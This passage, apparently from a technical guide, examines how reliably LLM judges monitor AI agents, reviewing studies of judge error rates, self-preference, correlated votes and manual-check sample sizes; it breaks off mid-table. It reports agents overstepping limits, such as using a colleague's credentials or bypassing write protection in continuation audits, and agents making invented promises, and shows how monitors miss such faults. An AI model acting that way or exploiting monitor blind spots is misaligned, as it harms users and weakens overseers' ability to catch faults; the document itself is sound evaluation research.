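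Some of these effects have more than one possible cause. A record has to be longer to hold events that are further apart, so the first experiment can't separate distance from length. For complex rules, the distance between events rose with the number of rules, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five, so the decline may not be due to the number of rules alone. The test with several simple rules isolates the effect of the number of rules better, because it kept length and distance fixed. The prompts also limited the answer to the word "valid" or "invalid", so a model that doesn't reason before answering couldn't search the record first. A judge that first writes down where each event occurs might do better, and so might newer models.

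Alamdari and colleagues found a similar weakness on the records of real language-model agents, which planned truck deliveries, cooked in a text game and carried out simple science tasks. A judge read a complete record and had to report which rules each action broke. The truck deliveries had 27 rules, such as delivering one package before another. In the alternative method, a model went through the record one step at a time and stated which simple facts were true, such as whether the agent had delivered a package. A program then applied the rules to those facts. After each step, the program rewrites each rule to leave only the unmet part. For example, once the agent has promised to waive the fee, the rule requires only a refund of the full £40.

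The combination of model and program had the highest F1 scores in all three settings, and with small models it still did better than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges a correct list of facts for every step didn't reliably help them, which suggests that they had more trouble connecting facts than recognising them. The comparison favours the program, because the correct answers came from the same program supplied with perfect facts, so it could lose points only through errors in the facts. The models stated 98% to 99% of the facts correctly in the science tasks but only 77% to 79% in the truck deliveries, so recognising single facts can also be hard.

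### Long logs from coding agents

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on longer and less tidy records. The benchmark gives coding agents routine tasks, such as completing a function or moving it to another file, and checks for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Code detects seven of them, and a judge reads the log to decide the other four: whether the agent read the files it needed and no others, followed the task's instructions, changed its working environment unnecessarily, or wasted computing resources. Three annotators labelled 200 runs on these four questions, with the label decided by majority. The table gives each judge's agreement with the labels, followed by Cohen's kappa.

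| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Instructions followed | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Environment changed | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Resources wasted | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

Do and colleagues conclude that judges agree strongly with people on every question except the one about instructions, which requires following all the agent's actions from start to end. The percentages support that conclusion, but most of the kappas don't. They attribute the low kappas on the last two questions to the rarity of violations, which makes agreement by chance almost certain. That explanation is correct, but the same rarity means that these 200 runs can't show whether a judge detects violations.

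The following counts are reconstructed from the published figures, assuming that the kappas use the same 200 majority labels. The annotators found one run in which the agent had changed its environment unnecessarily, and none of the three judges flagged it. Gemini flagged 14 other runs, Sonnet flagged 3 and DeepSeek flagged 51. The benchmark uses Gemini as its judge and reports such violations in up to 53% of runs for one combination of agent and task. Since the annotators confirmed none of Gemini's 14 flags, anyone relying on the 53% figure should first check a sample of the flagged runs by hand.

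The comparison between reading files and following instructions is more informative, at least for Gemini, whose kappa was less than half as high for following instructions. One line of the log can show that the agent opened a particular file, but whether it followed every instruction depends on all its actions taken together. A judge that always gave the same answer would have agreed with the labels on at least 75% of the runs, more often than any of the three judges did. Its kappa would be 0, however, so Gemini's 0.37 still shows some ability.

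Do and colleagues inspected the disagreements manually and found them concentrated in exceptionally long logs. They suspect that judges lose track of what has accumulated. But the prompts differed in other ways besides the distance between events. The prompt about files named the files and listed what counted as reading them, in the format of each agent's log. The prompt about instructions listed requirements and told the judge to be strict. For wasted resources, the annotators were told to label doubtful cases as sound, but the judge's prompt had no such rule. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from definitions that were vaguer or didn't match the annotators'.

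### One step or the whole trajectory

Whether to judge single steps or whole trajectories depends on where the evidence for an answer is. To decide whether an order number in a tool call is invented, a judge needs only that call and the history before it. But a judge that reads one step at a time can't see what happens later. If the agent writes "I'll book a courier for tomorrow" and then books one, nothing supports the promise when the agent makes it, but the agent keeps it later. Before labelling such a case, the shop would have to decide whether to judge the promise when it is made or at the end of the run.

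When the answer depends on several events, the results of Alamdari and colleagues support using a model to recognise each event and a program to connect them. This works for the waived fee, because once a model has found the promise, a program can compare the refund with the promised amount. But errors accumulate over the steps, as they do for a judge of single steps. A judge that reads the whole run at once avoids this, but has to find the relevant events among everything else. The program will do better if the rule depends on only a few events, because errors in the other labels then don't affect the result.

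To answer the promise question, a judge needs the agent's reply and the complete result of every tool call, but not the agent's thoughts or a verdict on whether the agent followed the refund procedure. Asking a separate judge only this question, and showing it only that record, avoids several of the difficulties in these experiments.

Lee and colleagues advise measuring errors separately for groups such as short and long responses, and this advice applies to whole conversations too. Suppose a judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on short conversations and 0.60 on long ones. If the share of faulty conversations that are long rises from 10% to 40%, the judge's overall sensitivity falls from 0.87 to 0.78, although the judge has not changed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* lists a test of trajectory length as its next step.

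The manager can run a small version of that test herself. She takes a conversation in which the agent waives a fee and later deducts it, and makes a longer version by adding 20 harmless messages between the two events. She does the same with a repaired copy in which the agent refunds the full amount. If the judge's paired discrimination is lower on the longer versions, the extra messages are the cause, since the fault is the same in both.

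## Leniency, wording and the choice of judge model

A judge that has all the evidence it needs and is asked about exactly one fault can still answer wrongly because of the model it runs on. Models differ in how readily they accept a reply and in how much the wording of the prompt affects them.

### Judges that accept too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used 14 language models both to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and to judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Invalid feedback suggested a wrong correction or described code that wasn't in the student's program. The judges typically accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (specificity) but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (sensitivity).

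A judge this lenient can still have high accuracy, because only 453 of the 5,973 labelled pieces of feedback (7.6%) were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much stricter, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues cite it as a strong model that struggles as a judge, yet its Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge that catches 25% of invalid feedback and accepts 96% of valid feedback.

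A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which marks feedback as invalid if at least four judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. In estimates of the share of each model's feedback that was valid, the veto's largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote.

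The error is small because mistakes cancel out. Of every 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 76 are invalid, and the veto flags 23 of these along with about 42 valid ones. The total of 65 flags is close to 76, even though nearly two thirds of the flags are wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the same labelled feedback, so the error on new feedback could be larger.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. If each judge independently caught a fifth of it, only 4% would get past all 14.

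Unreadable answers caused a separate error. The software couldn't match 9.7% of the verdicts to the feedback they were about, and the majority rule in effect counted each missing verdict as a vote against. The rule's largest error fell from 14.8 points to 4.8 after Jain and colleagues repaired most of these verdicts. The shop also has to decide how to treat an answer that is neither yes nor no, since counting it as a flag or as a clearance changes the measured rate.

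Their more accurate method extends the Rogan–Gladen correction to many judges at once. With 14 models writing feedback and 14 judging it, there are 196 observed flag rates and 42 unknowns: the share of invalid feedback from each model, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Even so, the flag rates alone can't determine the unknowns, because halving every share and doubling every judge's Youden's index, with its specificity unchanged, gives the same flag rates. The regression therefore uses human labels to fix the scale, penalising estimates that depart from the labelled values. Its largest error was 15.8 points without labels. With labels for one model's feedback it did about as well as the veto, and with labels for five models' feedback the error was 1.2 points.

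The comparison with the veto's 2.8 points seems to make the regression look better than it is, because the 1.2 is an average over six runs, each testing the one model left out, while the 2.8 is the worst of six results. The regression also assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every model's output, an assumption that failed badly when Fiedler shared a correction between two models.

All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models can be too strict instead. In Im's comparison of evaluators, GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's policy in its prompt flagged 40 of 55 correct conversations. The shop therefore can't assume that its judge is lenient and add an instruction to be strict.

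### The same policy in different words

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept agent trajectories fixed and changed only the written safety policy that the judge applied. Some rewrites restructured sentences, replaced words (such as "must not" with "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved the policy's meaning. Another test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, which should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe.

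To allow for chance variation, Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed between those runs. The three middle columns show the results. A negative value means rewording changed fewer verdicts than repetition did.

| Judge | Identical prompt | Sentences restructured | Words replaced | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
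| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that the four smaller judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones and can't tell them apart. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the change in meaning flipped more than three times as many verdicts as any rewording did. Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 flips under the lenient policy went from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly registered the difference. But the same policy change flipped verdicts about twice as often for some judges as for others, and the direction of the flips can't show which judges shifted by the right amount.

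GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts flipped no more often after rewording than after simple repetition. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31% of its flips occurred on clear-cut cases after a rewrite that kept the meaning. That share includes flips that repetition alone would have produced, so it is better evidence of noise on clear cases than of sensitivity to wording.

A judge's robustness to rewording also depends on the policy. Among the four smaller judges, rewording affected GPT-5.4-mini the least overall under the first policy and the most under a second one. A published ranking of robust judges is therefore a poor substitute for testing the shop's own prompt.

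The shop's first draft includes, as an exception, a sentence saying that polite phrases are not promises. Suppose the manager moves that sentence to the top, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.96 to 0.92. If she keeps using the old error rates, her corrected fault rate will rise from 5% to 9.4%, although the agent hasn't changed.

Before using the new prompt, she can check for this by running both versions on the same conversations and reading those whose verdicts change more often than they do when the same prompt is rerun. The check is worth doing even if only a header has changed. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe, though that range includes ordinary variation between runs.

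### A new judge model

Replacing the judge model changes more than rewording its prompt does, and a newer or larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. It compared each model with the next size or release on three sets of paired answers, making 18 tests in all. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from the smallest to the next size brought a reliable improvement, and only on two of the three sets.

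A fourth set is closer to the shop's task, because the judge rated 200 single answers on a three-level scale. The smallest Qwen3 model matched the human label on 59.5% of them and the largest on 53.0%. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that the larger model was better.

Two judges can make different errors even when their accuracy doesn't reliably differ, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable. The test Yang and colleagues used compares the number of errors the new model fixes with the number it introduces. If the new model fixes 30 errors and introduces 30 others, the test shows no difference.

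Suppose a new model catches 30 of the shop's 50 faults instead of 45, but raises 23 false alarms instead of 38. Like the old model, it makes 43 errors in 1,000 conversations, so its accuracy is still 95.7%. But correcting its 53 flags with the old model's error rates gives a fault rate of 1.5% instead of the true 5%, and the manager would wrongly think the agent had improved greatly.

### Why extra votes add little

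Several judges voting together might seem safer than one. Voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have the same variance and an average correlation $\rho$, their average error rate is as variable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. However many judges vote, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds almost nothing. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same Qwen3 judge several times on one of their datasets, its errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across samples, depending on the model's size. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth only 1.04 independent votes. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Mohammadi's majority vote over three verdicts also failed to catch the invented promises.

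Models from different companies are more independent, but they still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Among the six leading models they tested, the errors of judges from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those of three Gemini models.

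If the shop's judges shared their misses this strongly, a second opinion would be weak protection. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of faults. Independent judges would both miss 1% of faults. With a correlation of 0.56 they would both miss

$$0.1^2 + 0.56 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 6\%,$$

so when one judge missed a fault, the other would miss it about 60% of the time.

More independent votes don't guarantee a better result either. Hossain and colleagues combined all six leading models with five small open ones, which raised the effective number of votes to 3.8. The group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, because the added judges were much less accurate.

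*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result for nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 items, their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the group on one set and better on two others. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings.

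A group of judges can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) validates labels for online shopping data with 21 combinations of model and prompt. The group did better than any single combination, although its 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. If the shop uses a group, it can treat the group as one judge and measure the sensitivity and specificity of the combined verdict, without assuming that the members' errors are independent.

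### Biases found by comparing two answers

Much of the research on judge bias uses pairs of answers, and only some of its findings can apply to a yes-or-no judge. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They then made a change that shouldn't affect the choice, such as a different order, padding, an emotional tone or an invented citation. In one of the twelve tests they instead broke the better answer's reasoning, which should change the verdict. They also sent the original prompts twice so that they could subtract verdict changes that occur by chance.

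Averaged over the twelve tests, the median 2026 judge reacted wrongly to 9.7 of 100 prompts beyond chance, but the results varied widely between cues. Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts for the five 2026 judges, compared with 21 and 37 for two judges from 2024. None of the five showed a clear bias towards an answer that most people supposedly preferred or that a famous model had supposedly written. But all five were biased against the better answer when it was padded, and they were still swayed when its tone was changed or invented citations were added to it.

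Position bias can't arise when a judge reads only one record. Tone, padding and citations can appear in a single reply, so they could affect a yes-or-no verdict. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test single answers, though, so the 9.7 figure doesn't estimate the shop's error rate. In a comparison, a cue only has to change which of two answers the judge prefers. Both answers in each tone-test pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite may have reduced. The citations were invented, so distrusting them may have been sensible.

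The manager can test the cues that matter to her. To test tone, for example, she writes four versions of the kettle reply, in plain language and with a warm apology, each with and without the invented courier promise. If the apology lowers the judge's flag rate on the replies that contain the promise, the tone is causing the judge to miss the fault. If it raises the flag rate on the replies without the promise, the judge is mistaking politeness for a promise.

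Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. At the median, the 2026 LLM judges cost 37 times as much as these models. But all eight decision models showed position bias, and some were swayed by a claim about what the majority thought. Beyond chance, that claim changed 6 of 100 verdicts for the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it. So validating a language model doesn't validate a decision model built on it.

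### When the judge and the agent share a model

Self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output, does occur in yes-or-no judging. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge each other's work against criteria that code could check. They counted how often a judge accepted work that had failed a criterion and calculated the ratio

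$$\frac{\text{miss rate on the judge's own failures}}{\text{miss rate on failures by unrelated models}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each criterion was a test the program had to pass, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For some other models it was close to 1. On IFEval, which has simple instructions such as using no commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two reliably.

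GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely accepted failures by unrelated models, and 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The mistakes in its own programs might also have been harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how difficult the 12 judges found them, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three groups, though it was zero in the easiest group.

A shared misunderstanding could also produce this result without any preference. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread it the same way when it judges the program. Grouping by average difficulty doesn't remove that effect. The consequence for the shop is the same, because a judge that shares the agent's misunderstandings will miss the faults they cause.

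The effect on a total score can be smaller than a ratio of 20 suggests. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than its scoring of other models would predict, using a group of judges' verdicts as the reference. Self-preference was weaker in yes-or-no judging than in direct comparisons. Using a group of judges from five model families reduced it on IFEval but did not eliminate it.

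Hiding the author's name is unlikely to help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of judges that ranked medical answers, doing so removed only about 8% of the bias.

How the record is presented can matter more. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code they had just written, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The models rated a working piece of code above a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when they rated the code in the turn after writing it, and 89% when they wrote and rated it in one reply. In another test, judging in the same conversation made a model five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw. Merely telling the model that it had written the code had little effect.

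Constructed cases can miss this problem. When a model rated code by another model, the conversation format hardly affected its ratings, so a test set of such code would have made self-monitoring look reliable. The shop can avoid the problem by giving the record to the judge in a new conversation instead of asking the agent to review its own reply. If it must use the same model as both agent and judge, its test cases should include the agent's own faults.

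### What should trigger a new validation

The shop has to measure the judge again when it changes the judge model, the prompt or the agent. It can notice such changes only if it has recorded what it tested. Weng and colleagues propose a judge card that includes the exact model version, the test date, the output format and the rule for reading the answer. The shop's card should also contain the full prompt, the agent's version and the number of labels behind each error rate.

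The human labels describe the conversations, so they can still be used when the judge model changes. The manager can run the new model on the labelled test conversations and calculate its sensitivity and specificity. The same applies after an update to the software that runs the model, as Mohammadi's October runs showed. If an outside company supplies the model, she can catch unannounced changes by rerunning a fixed set of conversations every month, which requires no labels. If the judge normally changes 4 of 200 verdicts between runs and suddenly changes 15, she should find out why and measure its error rates again.

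The labels stay valid if a prompt edit keeps the meaning. If the edit changes what counts as a promise, she has to relabel the affected conversations before using the labels again, as she does when her criteria drift.

A new agent requires the most work, because labelled conversations with the old agent may not contain the new one's faults. If the new agent runs on the same model as the judge, the judge may miss more of its faults and make it look more honest than the old one. The shop therefore has to label some of the new agent's conversations before comparing the two. It should also replace the agent and the judge in different weeks, or run both judges on the same conversations, so that it can tell which replacement changed the rate.

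## How many manual checks are enough

Each new validation takes time, so the manager wants to read as few conversations as she can. Suppose she labels ten, compares her labels with the judge's verdicts and finds no errors. If the judge's true error rate is $p$ and its errors are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{10}$. A judge that is wrong one time in ten would therefore pass her check about 35% of the time.

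The exact 95% interval for the error rate ends at the value of $p$ that would produce an error-free sample only 2.5% of the time. For $n$ cases without an error, that value is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

| Cases checked, no errors found | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |

When no errors are found, the upper end of the 95% interval is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of cases, so doubling the cases halves it. When errors are common, halving the interval takes about four times as many cases. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) justifies its sample size by noting that 100 cases leave a margin of about ten points either way near an error rate of 50%. That was precise enough to compare rates of 53% and 99%. The shop's correction requires distinguishing a specificity of 0.96 from one of 0.94,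 which 100 cases couldn't do.

### A random hundred holds about five faults

An overall error rate also mixes misses with false alarms, and when faults are rare, a random sample measures the false-alarm rate much more precisely than the miss rate. At a base rate of 5%, 100 randomly chosen conversations include five faulty ones on average, and about one such sample in eight includes two or fewer. If the judge flags all five faulty conversations and none of the 95 sound ones, the interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 3.8%, while the interval for its miss rate runs from 0 to 52%.

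General advice on sample sizes can mislead her. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, on randomly chosen items that nobody used to tune the judge. That may be enough for quality ratings where every score is common, but 30 of the shop's conversations would contain only one or two faults.

The same guide advises calculating the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If it is below 0.2, the guide recommends either improving the judge or ignoring it and analysing the human labels alone. The shop's judge has a squared correlation of 0.46. With its verdicts on 1,000 other conversations and tuned prediction-powered inference, 200 random human labels would estimate the fault rate as precisely as about 325 human labels alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers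 a framework for calculating how many human labels are needed to reach a target precision. In both cases, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate the fault rate, but not the number of faults the manager must see to learn how many the judge misses.

### Checking flagged and cleared conversations separately

She can learn more from 100 checks by sampling the flagged and cleared conversations separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Of the month's 1,000 conversations, the judge flagged 83 and cleared 917. She reads 40 of the flagged ones and finds an unsupported promise in 22. She also reads 60 of the cleared ones and finds one with an unsupported promise that the judge missed.

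It would be wrong to calculate the sensitivity as 22 out of 23, or 96%, because she read nearly half of the flagged conversations but only a fifteenth of the cleared ones. Each checked flag represents 83/40 ≈ 2.1 conversations, and each checked clearance represents 917/60 ≈ 15.3. Weighting the results back gives

$$\text{sensitivity} \approx \frac{83 \times \frac{22}{40}}{83 \times \frac{22}{40} + 917 \times \frac{1}{60}} = \frac{45.7}{45.7 + 15.3} \approx 75\%.$$

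Without that one miss, the estimate would have been 100%. With a second miss, it would have been 60%.

Such an estimate can be far off. In the earlier full count of these conversations, the judge missed 5 of the 50 faults, so its sensitivity is 90%. A random sample of 60 of the 917 cleared conversations will include none of those five about 71% of the time, and exactly one about 25% of the time. The manager's most likely estimate is therefore 100%, and the next most likely is about 75%. She can't get 90%, because a single miss in her sample limits the estimate to 84% even if every flag she checked is right.

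One miss in 60 checks is compatible with misses in up to 8.9% of the 917 cleared conversations, or about 80. Even if the figure for the flagged conversations were exact, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36% to 98%. Precision takes far fewer manual checks to measure. It was 55% in the 40 checked flags, with an interval from 38% to 71%.

To estimate the sensitivity more precisely, she has to read more of the cleared conversations. A random sample of 300 would contain one or two of the five misses on average, and finding two would give an estimate of 88%. If she found none, the sensitivity would probably be above 80%.

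She can read fewer replies if she can guess where the misses are. Suppose a program finds that 117 of the cleared replies mention something still to come, such as a delivery, and the other 800 don't. She reads 50 of the 117 and 10 of the 800. One miss among the 50 counts as 2.3 missed faults and lowers the estimated sensitivity from 100% to 95%, but one miss among the 10 counts as 80 and lowers it to 36%. Reading so few of the larger group therefore relies on the program having found nearly all the risky replies.

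### Ten audits per judge

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, sampled this way to check three yes-or-no judges. They cut off 100 real coding-agent sessions partway through and had a model continue each one in the user's role, to see whether another agent would go beyond what the user had asked for. In one scenario, the agent could use a colleague's credentials, and in another, it could bypass a file's write protection. In the third, the user only asked questions, and the judge had to decide whether the agent changed any files.

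For each judge, one annotator read ten audits: four that the judge had flagged, three that it had cleared and three borderline ones. An audit counted as borderline if the judge had marked its verdict as a tough call, or if a broader judge had given the agent at least 4 out of 10 for overeagerness. The annotator saw the rubric and the conversation but not the verdict or the agent's name. Lim and Neo then weighted the results to represent all the audits.

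| Judge | Audits | Decided by the annotator | Agreed | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's credentials | 300 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Write protection | 600 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only questions | 300 | 10 | 7 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Lim and Neo say, correctly, that ten audits per judge can reveal a badly miscalibrated judge but can't give a tight limit on its error rate. A judge that guessed at random would agree with the annotator on all ten about once in a thousand tries. The perfect sensitivities, however, rest on very few cleared audits. The published rates imply that the credentials judge flagged only 8 to 13 of its 300 audits. It cleared almost all the others, and only three of those clearances were checked. If the judge had missed the behaviour in 3% of the audits it cleared, its sensitivity would be only about half, but a random sample of three would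 still contain no misses 91% of the time.

The annotator answered "can't tell" for two write-protection audits because the transcripts didn't contain enough evidence. Lim and Neo left these out of the agreement figures, since counting them as negatives would have assigned labels the annotator hadn't given. The shop should do the same and report how many cases it left out. If a person can't answer from the transcript, the judge's yes or no is partly a guess, and a judge prompt that allows "can't tell" might be better.

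All three disagreements were about the judge for the questions-only scenario and had the same cause. The agent had edited comments, Markdown text or a context document while answering a question. The human annotator didn't count these edits because they left the program's behaviour unchanged, but the rubric covers editing any file. Lim and Neo conclude that the annotator misread the rubric and the judge was right.

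They are correct by the written rubric, but the annotator's extra threshold is also a reasonable view of what a user would mind. This judge flagged 52 of its 300 audits. At the estimated precision of 0.55, only about 29 of those would count under the annotator's threshold. Ten audits are too few to make the 29 reliable, but they show that readers need to know which edits the rate includes.

### When the judge disagrees with itself as often

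*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 842 professional tasks, reports a much larger check. A GPT-5.5 judge decides whether an agent met each of a task's requirements, for both the finished work and the procedure. Li and colleagues ran the judge twice on 50 tasks carried out by Claude Opus 4.8 and compared both runs with human judgments on 941 decisions. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

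| Comparison | Decisions that differ | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run and second run | 31 | 3.29% | 2.1% to 4.8% |
| First run and human | 34 | 3.61% | 2.2% to 5.4% |
| Second run and human | 32 | 3.40% | 2.2% to 4.9% |

The judge's second run is a cheap and useful baseline for its agreement with the human. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores are inconsistent across repeated runs. This inconsistency limits how reliably a judge can match a person. Here the judge's answers differed from the human's about as often as they differed between its two runs.

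More than half of each run's remaining disagreements with the human were repeatable, so a vote over several runs wouldn't remove them. The two runs differed from the human 66 times in total but from each other only 31 times, so they must have both differed from the human on at least 18 of the same decisions. If the errors were random and independent, they would coincide about once. Either the judge consistently misread those requirements or the human was wrong. A second human could help to settle which, and would also show how often two people disagree on this task.

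The intervals are wider than they would be for 941 independent decisions, because Li and colleagues calculated them by resampling whole tasks. A judge that misunderstands one task may get several of that task's requirements wrong, so the decisions aren't independent. Judging by the width of the interval for the first run, they provide about as much information as 530 independent ones. The same applies if the manager labels several promises from each conversation. She learns less from 20 promises in each of five conversations than from one promise in each of 100.

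Even a large manual check covers only the judge it tested. Li and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge three agents' runs on the 50 tasks, and the agents kept the same order on all six scores. They take this as evidence that their rubrics are robust, which is fair for the ranking. But Opus 4.8 with written task instructions scored 52% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 30% with Sonnet on strict completion, which counts a task only if the agent meets every completion requirement. The average share of requirements it met fell only from 82% to 78%, but one extra failure is enough to fail a whole task. The human judgments gave a strict score of 54%, which supports GPT-5.5's level and not Sonnet's. However, they cover only Opus 4.8's work, and GPT-5.5's error rates could differ for the other seven agents in the benchmark.

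### Who labels, and what they can see

All these calculations treat the human label as correct. In the shop's sample of 60 cleared conversations, a single labelling mistake could create or hide the one miss and switch the estimated sensitivity between 75% and 100%. The manager should therefore label each conversation without knowing whether the judge flagged or cleared it. She also has to mix the two groups, because if she reads all the flagged conversations first, she will soon learn to expect faults.

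Rechecking labels can bias them. If the labeller rereads only the conversations where she and the judge disagree, every correction moves her labels towards the judge's verdicts, and any mistakes she shares with the judge go unnoticed. A colleague could instead label the disagreements mixed with a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which are which.

Manual checks need more than one rater, because one person's labels can be a poor guide to rare cases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined benchmarks of sentence pairs, in which one sentence is supposed to be acceptable and the other not. In BLiMP, an English benchmark, 5.5% of the pairs were faulty. Measured against the verdict of other people, one human judge found only 47% of the faulty pairs, and only 16% of the pairs that judge called faulty were in fact faulty. Grammaticality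 may be harder to agree on than an invented courier, but the base rate is close to the shop's.

Asking a single rater how sure they are may not reveal the doubtful cases. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the annotator reported high confidence in 199 of 200 judgments, so the ratings couldn't be used to separate clear responses from ambiguous ones. The 200 responses were also spread over too many categories to give reliable figures for each. The shop would have the same problem if it wanted separate error rates for refunds, deliveries and vouchers.

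*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used six raters: its first author, three volunteers and two language models. It reports the judge's agreement with each group separately, which matters because an author knows what result the paper is meant to show and a model may make the same mistakes as the judge. The raters checked the final label for each response rather than the smaller decisions behind it, because the label can be wrong even when most of those decisions are right. If the shop uses a model to list the promises and a program to match them with tool results, the manager should also check the final yes or no.

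### When both answers are defensible

Careful readers can disagree about a case that has no single correct answer. For example, an agent writes "you should hear from the courier soon", and the tool result shows that the courier company has received a collection request. One reader calls the message an unsupported promise, another calls it a fair summary, and a third could accept either answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how such cases distort validation when everyone has to choose yes or no.

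Let $\theta_{\text{yes}}$ be the share of people who find only yes defensible and $\theta_{\text{either}}$ the share who find both answers defensible. If a fraction $f$ of the undecided answer yes when forced to choose, the share of yes answers is

$$o_{\text{yes}} = \theta_{\text{yes}} + f\,\theta_{\text{either}}.$$

People and judges can have different values of $f$. In the invented example below, undecided people always answer no, perhaps to give the agent the benefit of the doubt, while Judge A always answers yes. A judge's percentages describe its answers over many runs.

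| | Only yes | Only no | Either | Answers yes when forced | Accepts yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
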